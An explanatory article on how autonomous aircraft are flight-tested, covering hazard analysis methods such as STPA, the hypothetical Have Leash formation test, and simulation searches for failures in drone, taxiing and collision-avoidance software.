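# Testing autonomous aircraft with safe scenarios and constrained high-risk cases

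## Why autonomous aircraft need both safe and high-risk tests

An autonomous aircraft uses software to make flight decisions that a pilot would otherwise make, whether or not it carries people. Before it goes into service, its developers have to find out how the software behaves in the air. The situations they most need to know about, such as another aircraft on a collision course, a failing sensor close to the ground, or a storm across the route, are also the most likely to destroy the aircraft. Test teams therefore fly in mild conditions with plenty of room for error, and also stage dangerous situations after limiting how much harm a mistake could do.

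### What the software decides

An ordinary autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold a heading, altitude or route that the pilot has selected, while the pilot listens to the radio, looks out for traffic and judges the weather ahead. Some airliner autopilots can land the aircraft, but the crew still decides whether to attempt the landing and whether to abandon it. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems and aviation safety at Stanford, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) that present cockpit automation works within narrow bounds, while the newer systems are meant to handle a broader range of unexpected situations.

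A CNN reporter rode in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common in regional cargo work. The American company Merlin had fitted it with its Merlin Pilot system. A language model received instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft turned onto its new course. Later the system flew the approach in a slight crosswind and landed.

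The amount of control a human keeps varies, even within one flight. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, define an autonomous system as one to which a human has delegated bounded authority to make decisions and act on them. A human is "in the loop" if the system takes no action without approval, "on the loop" if it acts by itself while the human watches and guides, and "out of the loop" if it acts more or less independently. By these definitions, Merlin's pilot was in the loop for the turn and seems to have been on the loop for the landing. A test team has to track the human's role because a person who approves each action will block some of the software's errors before anyone can observe their effects.

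### Why nobody can read a learned controller

Autonomy does not require machine learning. Hobbs and Li point out that the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash, contains no neural network. Merlin's system appears to combine machine learning with conventional methods. *Merlin Civil Mil Cert Programs*, a slide deck by Merlin presenter Trank (2024), lists "autopilot gain scheduling" among the Caravan's functions. In this conventional method, engineers decide beforehand how strongly the controller should react at each speed or configuration.

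Checking conventional software starts from a written requirement, such as "below 200 feet, climb away if the aircraft is more than 30 feet to one side of the runway centreline." A programmer writes code to meet it, a reviewer traces the requirement to the code and back, and a test runs the code. Approval of civil aircraft software relies heavily on this kind of tracing.

A neural network is built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results to another number called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. In supervised learning, the training program adjusts them until the network reproduces a set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the program adjusts the weights and biases to favour actions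 that earned higher rewards.

A small imaginary network with five inputs (height, speed, descent rate, distance to the runway and sideways drift), two layers of fifty units, and three outputs for pitch, roll and throttle has 3,003 weights and biases. A reviewer could print them all, and could review the program that multiplies them in an afternoon. But the program doesn't contain the rule about the centreline, and the reviewer couldn't identify the weights that hold it. This is what Hobbs and Li mean when they call such a network effectively a black box.

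Testing every input is impractical. A hundred values for each of the five inputs already make ten billion combinations, with gaps between them. The training target can also be wrong. A reward based only on distance from the centreline at touchdown does not penalise a landing hard enough to break the undercarriage. The traditional remedy of carrying three or four copies of a component does not help much either, since identical networks given the same input will make the same mistake. Hobbs and Li expected run-time assurance to be the most likely near-term route to certification. In this approach, a simpler system monitors the complex one and corrects it near a safety limit. Whatever the route, much of the evidence has to come from watching the controller fly.

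### How a flight test works

Flight testing is organised around the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, weights and manoeuvring loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Engineers predict the envelope by calculation and simulation, and test crews then confirm it in stages. Autonomous aircraft also need a defined operating domain, the airspace, weather and traffic conditions in which the software is meant to work. An aircraft can be well within its flight envelope while its software is in a situation it was not trained or designed to handle.

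A test point is one planned condition or manoeuvre to fly and measure, such as an automatic approach at 90 knots with a five-knot crosswind. The team writes it on a test card, along with the conditions for starting, the steps, the data to record and the limits. During the flight, engineers in a ground control room each watch a few of the measurements the aircraft transmits, and one person talks to the crew. The system under test may be the whole autonomous controller or only part of it, such as the software that detects traffic.

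The order of the test points matters as much as their content. In a build-up, the team flies the easier or safer points first and moves on only when the results match prediction. Even a good result is a reason to stop if it was unexpected, because the engineers' model of the aircraft is wrong somewhere, and they were relying on that model to judge whether the next point was safe.

Two further protections apply during the test point. A safety pilot on board watches the system under test and can take control at any time. An abort rule ends the test point as soon as a specified condition is met. The team sets that condition before the flight because people in the middle of an expensive test are tempted to wait another second to see whether the aircraft recovers.

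These protections may not work close to the ground. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 10 feet per second, the safety pilot needs three seconds to notice a fault and take over, and the aircraft sinks another 40 feet before it starts to climb. It loses 70 feet in total. If the abort rule applies at 200 feet, that leaves a margin of 130 feet. If the fault occurs below 70 feet, in the last seven seconds before the aircraft reaches the runway, the safety pilot may be too late. A sensible test program therefore starts with approaches that the crew breaks off high up, and lets the system continue to the ground only after many of those have gone as predicted.

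Intervention also has a price in information. When the safety pilot takes over, nobody learns whether the system would have corrected itself.

### The dilemma, and two kinds of test

Flight tests can kill people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first published its order on flight test risk in the late 1990s, after a fatal 1996 accident involving one of its own flight testers, according to a talk in the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*. Everyone who takes part in certification flight tests must follow the current version, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021).

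Flying only in good conditions exposes the software to very little that could make it fail. Suppose a landing system has one serious flaw, which is that it ignores an aircraft crossing its path in the last mile before the runway. If such a crossing happens once in 10,000 landings, a programme of 500 ordinary landings has about a 5 percent chance of including one. The most likely outcome is 500 good landings that leave the flaw undetected. Arranging for an aircraft to cross the approach can reveal the flaw on the first attempt, but it can also cause a collision.

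Autonomous aircraft need two kinds of test. A safe scenario is an ordinary or mild situation with margins wide enough to leave time to recover from an error. A constrained high-risk test reproduces a dangerous kind of situation, with deliberate limits that keep the possible harm small.

For the landing system, the safe scenario is a straight approach to an empty runway in calm air and daylight, with a safety pilot at the controls. The team learns whether the system finds the runway, holds the descent path and levels off at the right height, and whether the safety pilot can disconnect it cleanly. A system that strays from its path in calm air should not fly near other traffic. Engineers also use the calm approaches as a baseline for judging all later results.

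In the high-risk version, a second aircraft crosses the approach, and the system has to decide whether to continue, slow down or abandon the landing. The aircraft carrying the system under test is called the ownship, and the one it must avoid is called the intruder. The team might keep the two at different heights throughout, replace the intruder with a simulated one, or take everyone out of the ownship. The US military's safety standard, which Hobbs and Li reproduce, rates a hazard by its likelihood and its severity. A height difference makes a collision less likely, while an empty ownship only makes it less severe. The standard ranks any death as "catastrophic" and the loss of an aircraft worth between one and ten million dollars, with nobody hurt, one step lower, as "critical". Either kind of limit may also make the test less realistic. For example, an intruder that passes well overhead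 is an easier problem than one at the same height, unless the team finds a way to make the system treat it as a threat.

"Safe" and "high-risk" are working labels with no legal meaning. No flight is free of risk, so "safe" refers only to the margins. "High-risk" describes the situation that a test reproduces, whereas test organisations often use the phrase for the danger that remains after all precautions. A test can be high-risk in the first sense but not the second. For example, a crossing by a computer-generated intruder, flown at 5,000 feet, is a constrained high-risk test, but it probably exposes the crew to less danger than a routine landing in a gusty crosswind. Whether a test counts as safe or high-risk also depends on the aircraft and on what its developers already know. A new system's first automatic touchdown would hardly count as safe, even in still air.

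### Three questions that people confuse

A test flight raises three separate questions: whether the test was safe, whether the system behaved well in it, and whether the system is safe in service. Press releases about successful flights tend to answer all three as if they were one question.

In the crossing-intruder example, the system might fly straight on without reacting and pass 500 feet beneath the other aircraft because the team had planned that gap. The test would safely expose a lethal flaw at the cost of some fuel. Alternatively, the system might correctly break off the landing, but the two aircraft could still pass uncomfortably close because the intruder's pilot had drifted down to the wrong height. That test would be unsafe despite the system's good performance, and the team would have to repair its procedures before flying again.

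An aircraft's safety in service also depends on how often it will meet situations like the tested ones, on the situations nobody tested, and on who will be on board. Merlin's chief executive, Matt George, told CNN that the aim is to put AI beside human pilots and that pilotless passenger flights are still far away. Jason Ambrosi, who heads the largest North American pilots' union, says two trained and rested pilots are the most important safety feature on any airline flight. If a pilot stays on board, testers have to show that the software and pilot are safe together, including that the pilot will notice in time when the software goes wrong. Without a pilot, the software has to meet the standard alone, so test flights on which a safety pilot stepped in count against it.

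### The Caravans of 2026

Several companies are now flying autonomous Caravans. Merlin landed one autonomously on 17 July at AirVenture, an annual air show in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, and says it had already made hundreds of autonomous flights at its test sites (Merlin, 2026). Certification has been slower. In its 2024 slides, the company planned on approval in New Zealand by the end of 2025. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's regulators completed a software-verification review of the flight-control and automated communication functions in August 2026. *Merlin Labs Wins New Zealand Approval for AI Flight System Certification Path* (Van der Merwe, 2026) reports that they had also accepted Merlin's plan for certifying the system, but not the system itself.

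Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, aims to fly cargo under a remote pilot's supervision. It describes an autopilot that stays on from taxi to landing, and a radar and the FAA's collision-avoidance logic, ACAS X, that resolve conflicts with other traffic. According to NASA, an earlier test at Hollister, California, followed pre-approved flight paths, which is close to a purely safe scenario. In October 2026 the company's Caravan taxied, took off and landed autonomously at Albuquerque, New Mexico's largest commercial airport, which handles both military and civilian traffic (Daleo, 2026, *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*). The FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was aboard, according to AVweb's *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport*, so an outsider cannot tell what protected that flight against a software error. Reliable Robotics had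 flown a Caravan with nobody on board in 2023.

A third company, Joby, made the longest journey when its Caravan crossed the United States in stages in September 2026. Case's *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* reports that a pilot on the ground supervised and spoke to air traffic control, and that the safety pilot in the cockpit never touched the controls. The aircraft changed course around thunderstorms and used some airports that were new to it. This is decent evidence that it behaved well in the conditions it met, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in service. Joby reports some 800 automated flight hours in all, while civil avionics must keep catastrophic failures to around one in a billion flight hours, a rate that no test programme could confirm by flying alone.

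Merlin's next trial removes a protection that the Joby flight kept, a pilot on board who could take over. The company will evaluate uncrewed medical evacuation with its Caravans in a $500,000 demonstration in Morocco, according to Ryan (2026), in *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations*. In service, such a flight would also have a patient in the cabin.

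## From hazard analysis to a list of test points

A test team has to decide which situations to test before it can write test cards. Most teams start by listing what could go wrong during the test. They use the list to choose precautions and, for an autonomous aircraft, to identify the situations in which the software most needs watching.

### The traditional worksheet

The usual method is test hazard analysis, in which the team fills in a worksheet for each hazard. The FAA's flight test order defines a hazard as a condition, event, object or circumstance that could lead to an unplanned or undesired effect. The order's worked example is a test of minimum control speed, the lowest speed at which a pilot can control an aircraft after an engine stops. The hazard is loss of control. One cause is slowing below the wing's stall speed, and the effect is that the aircraft hits the ground. Mitigations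 make the hazard less likely or its effect less severe. For this test, the team can set a minimum altitude, approach the critical speed in small steps, and agree beforehand who will call an end to the run.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process* describes a US Air Force version that separates two kinds of mitigation. "Minimizing procedures", such as a minimum speed, stop a cause from producing the hazard. "Corrective actions", such as a practised stall recovery, stop the hazard from becoming an accident. Corrective actions matter more than usual with a neural network, because nobody can list every reason why the network might turn the aircraft the wrong way, but a safety pilot with enough height can recover whatever the reason.

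The team then grades each hazard's probability, from improbable to frequent, and its severity, from no safety effect to catastrophic. The two grades together determine a risk level of low, medium, high or "avoid". The FAA calls its probability grades subjective and says they are unrelated to the numerical failure rates in its certification rules.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, and organisations disagree about how much should depend on it. In the Air Force process, it determines how senior the approving officer must be, up to a general for a high-risk test. The FAA uses the risk before mitigation instead. Textron Aviation, which makes Cessna aircraft, rates its tests only after mitigation, and Purvis (2022) acknowledges in *Textron Aviation Flight Test Safety Risk Management* that this departs from the FAA order. The FAA's rule looks better suited to autonomous aircraft,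 because a team that overestimates how quickly its safety pilot can react will underestimate the residual risk. Under the Air Force rule, that mistake could send the plan to a less senior officer.

A hazard that is missing from the list is never graded. Eisen argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool for Comprehensive Flight Test* that teams mostly build the list by brainstorming, and often copy the whole analysis from an earlier programme and edit the differences. That may work tolerably for a stall test on another business jet, but a team flying a new kind of learned controller has no earlier programme to copy.

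### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a control problem. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram showing who or what gives each command and what information comes back. For each command, the team asks whether there are situations in which it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out why a person or a piece of software might make each of these errors.

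Suppose collision-avoidance software can order a climb. The order is unsafe if the intruder is overhead. When a climb is needed, the software can also cause a collision by withholding the order, giving it five seconds late, or cancelling it before the two paths have separated. Every component may be working as designed in all four cases, so an engineer who asks only what happens when a part breaks can easily miss them.

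*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a trial in which experts from the FAA, NASA and other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already analysed by standard methods. The experts learned what had gone wrong with those systems in service only after they had finished their analysis. They had found real flaws that the earlier teams overlooked.

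This is good evidence that the standard methods leave gaps, but weaker evidence that STPA is the best way to fill them. Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, the exercises were limited in scope, and the findings come from the participants' own surveys and evaluations. A second team doing a new review might have found some of the same flaws without STPA.

### The Have Leash test

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. In the test, a neural network flies a "wingman" aircraft into formation behind a piloted lead aircraft, a manoeuvre known as a rejoin. The wingman, either a Learjet or the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16), carries a safety pilot and a filter that corrects dangerous commands. The analysis builds on *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product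 Testing* (Montes, 2016), which studied an earlier rejoin test with a conventional controller.

Hobbs and colleagues began with five types of accident: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to or loss of an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to meet the mission's goals. They include mission failure partly because a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to the same risks again. Six hazards could lead to these accidents.

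| Hazard | Accidents it could lead to |
|---|---|
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or to terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft loses control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, consequences of entering prohibited airspace |
| The aircraft manoeuvres violently enough to hurt the pilot or exceed structural limits | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage |
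| The aircraft loses its test data before anyone can retrieve it | Mission failure |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | Mission failure |

Hobbs and colleagues also wrote four "soft" constraints, which the wingman should respect but which are not strictly enforced. When the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. Within the same distance, the wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can keep the lead in sight. Between 300 and 100 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second, so that part of the approach lasts at least 20 seconds. It should also stay 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown in the past minute, to avoid the turbulent jet wash.

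These constraints are soft because the danger grows with time. Crossing the jet wash quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can lead to loss of control. The developers can use the constraints as penalties in training, and the safety pilot watches for violations in flight.

The 50-foot gap also depends on direction. If *d* is the horizontal distance between the reference points of the two aircraft and *θ* is the wingman's angle off the lead's tail, then

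gap = *d* cos *θ* − (lead's reference point to its tail) − (wingman's reference point to its nose).

Hobbs and colleagues put the wingman's nose 25 feet from its reference point. If the lead's tail is also 25 feet from its own reference point, *d* must be at least 100 feet when the wingman is directly behind the lead and at least 200 feet when it is 60 degrees off the tail. A test card that specified only "150 feet" would therefore allow both a comfortable position directly behind the lead and a violation at 60 degrees.

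### From one hazard to a test point

The first hazard is coming too close to the lead. One unsafe command is a turn towards the lead when there is no room for it. The network may issue this command because its training didn't penalise getting close, or because it has wrong information. In their STPA tables, Hobbs and colleagues include a case where the wingman is on a collision course and receives a position report too late, perhaps because the lead's sensors update position and velocity at different rates. They therefore require the wingman to have "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in these reports.

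A pilot cannot fly a test point defined only as "reasonable" or "small", so the team has to supply numbers. Suppose the lead is flying at 300 knots, about 500 feet per second, and its position report arrives two seconds late. A wingman that treated the old position as current would be wrong by about 1,000 feet. A better design projects the old position forward along the lead's last known course, which leaves almost no error if the lead is flying straight. But if the lead has just entered a turn with 30 degrees of bank, it will be about 37 feet to the side of the projected path after two seconds, and about 84 feet after three. The first error is most of a 50-foot gap, and the second exceeds it.

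The team can now write a test point. The wingman starts half a mile behind, the lead enters a 30-degree turn, and the position report arrives two seconds late. Engineers record the lead's true position and the wingman's estimate of it, and they expect a difference of about 37 feet at that moment. The crew breaks off if the true distance falls below 300 feet. Before this run, the team flies the same approach with neither the turn nor the delay, then with the turn alone, then with the delay alone. If the wingman makes an error in the final run, the engineers can tell whether the turn, the delay or the combination caused it.

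The programme has five objectives. The first three are to evaluate how well the protective filter keeps the aircraft apart, how well it keeps the wingman inside a set area, and whether it can do both at once. The other two are to evaluate the rejoin when flown by a network trained without the filter and by one trained with it. In every case the team also compares the flight with its simulation. Some filter tests use a scripted controller instead of the network, which is sensible because the team can then choose exactly which dangerous command the filter has to correct.

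### Both methods on a scaled airliner

A team at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre compared STPA with traditional test hazard analysis on a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320. The model had six electric propellers. McCafferty and Bumgardner report in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test* that the team examined 33 commands and identified 73 unsafe ways of giving or withholding them.

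Some of the most useful findings concerned the handover between the human operator and the automatic guidance. An indicator showed that the guidance system was healthy and able to take control, but not whether it had control. An operator could therefore watch the aircraft without realizing that nobody was flying it. The team proposed an audible tone when control returned to the operator, and a second crew member to watch the control mode. A traditional worksheet might have listed "guidance failure" without covering what the operator would believe at that moment.

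STPA also led the team to correct its understanding of the aircraft. The members had thought one unit was a controller until the design engineers explained that it was an ethernet switch. They also disagreed with the documentation about whether a roll command moved the flaps, until the programmer confirmed that the instruction was in the code but was disabled. McCafferty and Bumgardner regard this shared understanding as one of the main benefits. The team sorted its proposed mitigations into groups such as training, checklist items and design changes. It then picked out those that called for checking whether a function worked and treated them as potential test points.

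The method could not determine whether the team had chosen the right batteries. It produced only the general hazard of limited aircraft performance, which led to a discussion of battery capacity but could not replace the engineering calculation. McCafferty and Bumgardner also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with this method. The team left component failures out of its analysis because an earlier study had covered them.

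STPA took much longer than the traditional exercise and also required 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials. McCafferty and Bumgardner judge that it is likely to reveal more risks, but they don't report how many hazards each method found. Their trial also can't separate the effect of STPA from that of studying the aircraft closely for a long time, since the team knew little about the design when it began. The two methods seem to work best together, with conventional analysis used for parts and known flight test techniques, and STPA for commands, displays and hand-overs.

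### Dividing up the operating domain

Hazard analysis identifies types of situations, such as a late position report during a turn. Each one can arise at many speeds, from many directions and in different weather, so the team divides the operating domain into parameters and chooses a few values of each.

For a rejoin, a test team might choose five closing speeds, eight approach angles, four kinds of weather and three arrangements of nearby traffic. These make 5 × 8 × 4 × 3 = 480 combinations. Adding five manoeuvres by the lead aircraft and three lengths of delay brings the total to 7,200. At twelve test points per flight, the team would need 600 flights to try each combination once.

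Careful selection shortens the list. For the first four parameters, 40 well-chosen runs can include every pair of values at least once, so that each speed occurs with each angle, each angle with each kind of weather, and so on. However, all 40 runs may miss a fault that appears only at one particular combination of speed, angle and weather. Engineers also use judgement to add cases near the limits of the domain and cases that the hazard analysis gives them a specific reason to worry about.

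Choosing the parameters is at least as hard as choosing their values. Lukić, Sprockhoff and colleagues (2023), at the German Aerospace Center, worked with software that detects other aircraft in images. They first described its operating domain by two parameters, a height difference of at most 100 feet between the intruder and the ownship and a combined speed of at most 500 knots. In a flight simulator, a passenger jet passed a Cessna at a height difference of 100 feet, then at 200 feet. In the example log, the software detected the other aircraft at three of eight recorded positions in each run.

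Lukić and colleagues take the detections in the first run as support for their original limits. However, height difference and speed hardly changed during each pass, so something else must have affected when the software detected the jet, most likely its distance or the viewing angle. A test card that gave only height and speed would leave out the condition that determined success or failure.

### Sorting the cases

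The team sorts its cases by asking what would happen in each one if the system did the worst thing it could. If the safety pilot would still have ample time to recover, the case is a safe scenario. In Have Leash, a safe scenario would be a rejoin in clear daylight behind a lead that flies straight, with the wingman stopping well over 500 feet away.

If there would not be enough time, the team looks for a limit that reduces the harm without changing the problem. The late report during a turn can become a constrained high-risk test, because the team can replace the lead with a computer-generated aircraft. The network receives the lead's position only as data, so the problem is the same whether or not a real aircraft is there. Software that used a camera to find the lead would need a real aircraft or convincing artificial images.

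Some cases stay in simulation because no limit makes them acceptable in flight. Hobbs and colleagues identify two conditions that could cause several of their listed hazards: a pilot losing consciousness under high acceleration and a hostile party taking control of the aircraft. Staging either one in close formation would be too dangerous. In Have Leash, every flight scenario is simulated before it is flown, but these cases have no later flight to check the simulation against.

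This is a serious weakness, since simulators are often least accurate in extreme conditions. McCafferty and Bumgardner's operators were to practise recovering from loss of control in a simulator that did not model out-of-control flight correctly. They were told to concentrate on the control inputs and ignore how the simulated aircraft responded.

The team can also exclude a condition from the test. Have Leash permits no flights at night or in cloud, and the safety pilot takes over if other traffic comes close. These limits make the test safer, but the results do not show how the network would behave in the excluded conditions. An aircraft in service may still fly into cloud by mistake. Krause, Reglitz and colleagues (2025) allow for this in *Identification of critical test scenario groups for aircraft functions based on operational design domains*. They generate critical test cases for drone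 flight control in simulation and group them, including some that explore behaviour outside the operating domain as well as those that check behaviour inside it.

### Hazards that nobody imagined

Even a careful team can miss an obvious hazard. The first hazard list for the scaled airliner had five entries, and none covered a person on the ground touching a moving propeller or a high-voltage part, a hazard the team added in a later round. For Have Leash, Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or ground crew will notice any condition the plan does not foresee. That is reasonable for a storm or a stray aircraft, but less so for a fault inside a neural network that has no visible effect until the network issues a bad command. In a talk for the European Flight Test Safety Workshop, the test engineer Ben Luther describes a class of complex systems whose expected performance nobody can know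 in advance.

Engineers cannot write a test point for a hazard that nobody has imagined. An automated search in simulation can find dangerous combinations that no engineer thought of, but only among conditions already built into the simulator.

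## Finding dangerous cases in simulation before flight

A simulator can run thousands of encounters in the time it takes to prepare one flight. The team developing ACAS Xa, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance logic for large piloted aircraft, flew only 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Teams therefore use software to search simulations for situations where the aircraft fails, and save flight time for the most informative ones.

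### Random sampling

The simplest method is to simulate situations drawn at random from a statistical model of what the aircraft will encounter in service. If the model is accurate, the fraction of simulation runs that fail is an estimate of the failure rate in service.

Serious failures are rare in a mature system. Katz and colleagues give the example of a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. If its probability is one in a billion per encounter, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Importance sampling reduces this number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they would occur, then correcting the estimate. For example, if steep descents are fifty times more common in the simulator than in reality, each one gets a fiftieth of the weight. A team that only wants examples of failure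 can skip the correction and search directly for failures.

### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification is a search for a case that breaks a stated requirement. It works best when the requirement is a number and not just a pass or fail. For a drone that must stay a certain distance from obstacles, the number can be

margin = the smallest value, over the whole flight, of (distance to the nearest obstacle − required distance).

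A negative margin is a violation. If the required distance is 1 metre, a drone that passes an obstacle at 1.8 metres has a margin of 0.8 metres, and one that passes at 1.3 metres has a margin of 0.3 metres. Both flights meet the requirement, but the second is closer to failure, so an optimisation program will try variations of it next.

In *StellaUAV*, Schmidt and Pretschner (2022) applied this method to PX4, a widely used open-source drone autopilot, with its obstacle-avoidance extension. They defined 32 types of situation that differed in terrain, wind, fog and obstacles. For each type, a genetic algorithm repeatedly kept the cases with the smallest margins, combined their settings and altered them slightly. They ran the search three times for each type, with 500 simulated flights each time, for a total of 48,000 flights.

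The drone broke the 1-metre limit in 27 of the 32 types. All 27 included a moving obstacle, and the other five had only stationary ones. The search found an average of 243 violations per 500 flights with two moving obstacles in moderate wind and heavy fog, but only three with one moving obstacle among three stationary ones in strong wind and clear air.

Any drone will fail if an obstacle comes at it fast enough. Schmidt and Pretschner therefore capped the obstacles' speed and kept them away from the take-off and landing areas. With these limits, the drone could probably have avoided most of the violations, though this isn't proven for each one. The obstacles also moved only in straight lines, so the study provides little evidence about traffic that turns.

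### A taxiing network that failed in the afternoon

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a conventional controller steers. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested the system in the X-Plane flight simulator in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. The Boeing members of the team didn't tell the Berkeley members which images had trained the network, so the testers could not target known gaps in the training data.

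The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres off the centreline. It had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In about 4,000 randomly chosen runs, the aircraft met this requirement in only 55.2 percent and left the runway in 9.1 percent. Failures were common enough for random sampling to find them.

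Plots of the results showed that the network performed poorly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and at about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings. The network also did badly on clear afternoons but well at noon, when the light was brightest. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appeared in the image shortly after noon. When they reran the clear-sky tests with shadows turned off in the simulator, the irregular afternoon results disappeared. They also replayed the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering.

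They then retrained the network on new simulated images.

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version handled the crossing better but did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues added images of the crossing to an existing training set, and the success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent. A team that fixes one failure by retraining therefore has to repeat the whole search for failures. Fremont and colleagues say that even a 14 percent failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype never meant for service. The retrained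 networks were also trained and tested in the same simulator, so the 86 percent success rate may overstate how well they would perform on a real runway.

### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the smallest margin can find a case that would almost never happen, such as a pilot who dives at another aircraft at the last second. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close.

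The simulation advances in steps. At step *t*, the aircraft and their surroundings are in a state *sₜ*, and a disturbance *xₜ* occurs. A disturbance is anything uncertain that the system under test does not control, such as a gust or a pilot's decision to turn. A statistical model supplies *p*(*xₜ* | *sₜ*), the probability of that disturbance in that state. If *E* is the set of failure states and the run ends at step *n*, the task is to choose the disturbances that

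maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*xₙ₋₁* | *sₙ₋₁*), subject to *sₙ* ∈ *E*.

Suppose one failure requires a sudden dive, which has a probability of one in a million, and another requires four mild turns in a row, each with a probability of one in twenty. The four turns together have a probability of one in 160,000, about six times that of the dive. Adaptive stress testing therefore scores the turns higher, even if the dive brings the aircraft closer together.

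The search uses reinforcement learning, with rewards for making the system under test fail. Each step before the end adds log *p*(*x* | *s*) to the total reward. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus, and a run that ends safely receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than a safe run. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found a failure, because a pass at 900 feet scores better than one at 3,000 feet.

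The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state Lee and colleagues could not read. They controlled it through seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator will produce. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter. The search for failures between two aircraft worked as follows:

1. The program resets the simulator to a fixed starting encounter.
2. It chooses a seed for the next second, either a new one or one it has already tried at that point.
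3. The simulator uses the seed to draw the pilots' next commands and moves the aircraft. It returns the probability of those commands, the miss distance, and whether a near mid-air collision has occurred.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until a near mid-air collision occurs or the run reaches 50 steps.
5. It adds up the rewards and updates its estimate of how promising each earlier choice was.
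6. It starts again, and after 2,000 rounds it returns the encounter with the highest total.

When the program chooses among seeds it has already tried, it takes the one with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* √(log *N* / *m*),

where *Q* is the average total reward after choosing that seed, *N* is the number of visits to that point in the encounter, *m* is the number of times the program has chosen the seed there, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours seeds that the program has rarely tried, so it does not settle too early on the first promising encounter.

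Lee and colleagues ran 100 of these searches with two aircraft, and 18 ended in a near mid-air collision. With three aircraft, 25 of 100 did. The starting positions were already likely to lead to conflict, and the search then chose the worst pilot commands it could find, so these figures are not accident rates. Random sampling from the two-aircraft starting positions found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time.

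In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first instruction. In one case, ACAS X issued an instruction to climb, but by the time the pilot responded, the aircraft had dropped below the other one, so the climb brought them together. Other failures involved fast turns combined with steep descents, pilots who first manoeuvred against the instruction, or sudden vertical manoeuvres towards the other aircraft, and most had more than one cause.

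The three-aircraft searches exposed a design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each tells the other not to climb or not to descend. An aircraft that receives contradictory messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some encounters, all three received contradictory messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, so the result is decent evidence that the method finds real flaws.

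The ranking depends on the accuracy of the probability model. Lee and colleagues believe that the sudden vertical manoeuvres are even rarer than their model predicts, partly because it left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive. Once the search finds one kind of failure, it also looks only for more probable versions of it, so a team has to run the search from many starting positions to find other kinds.

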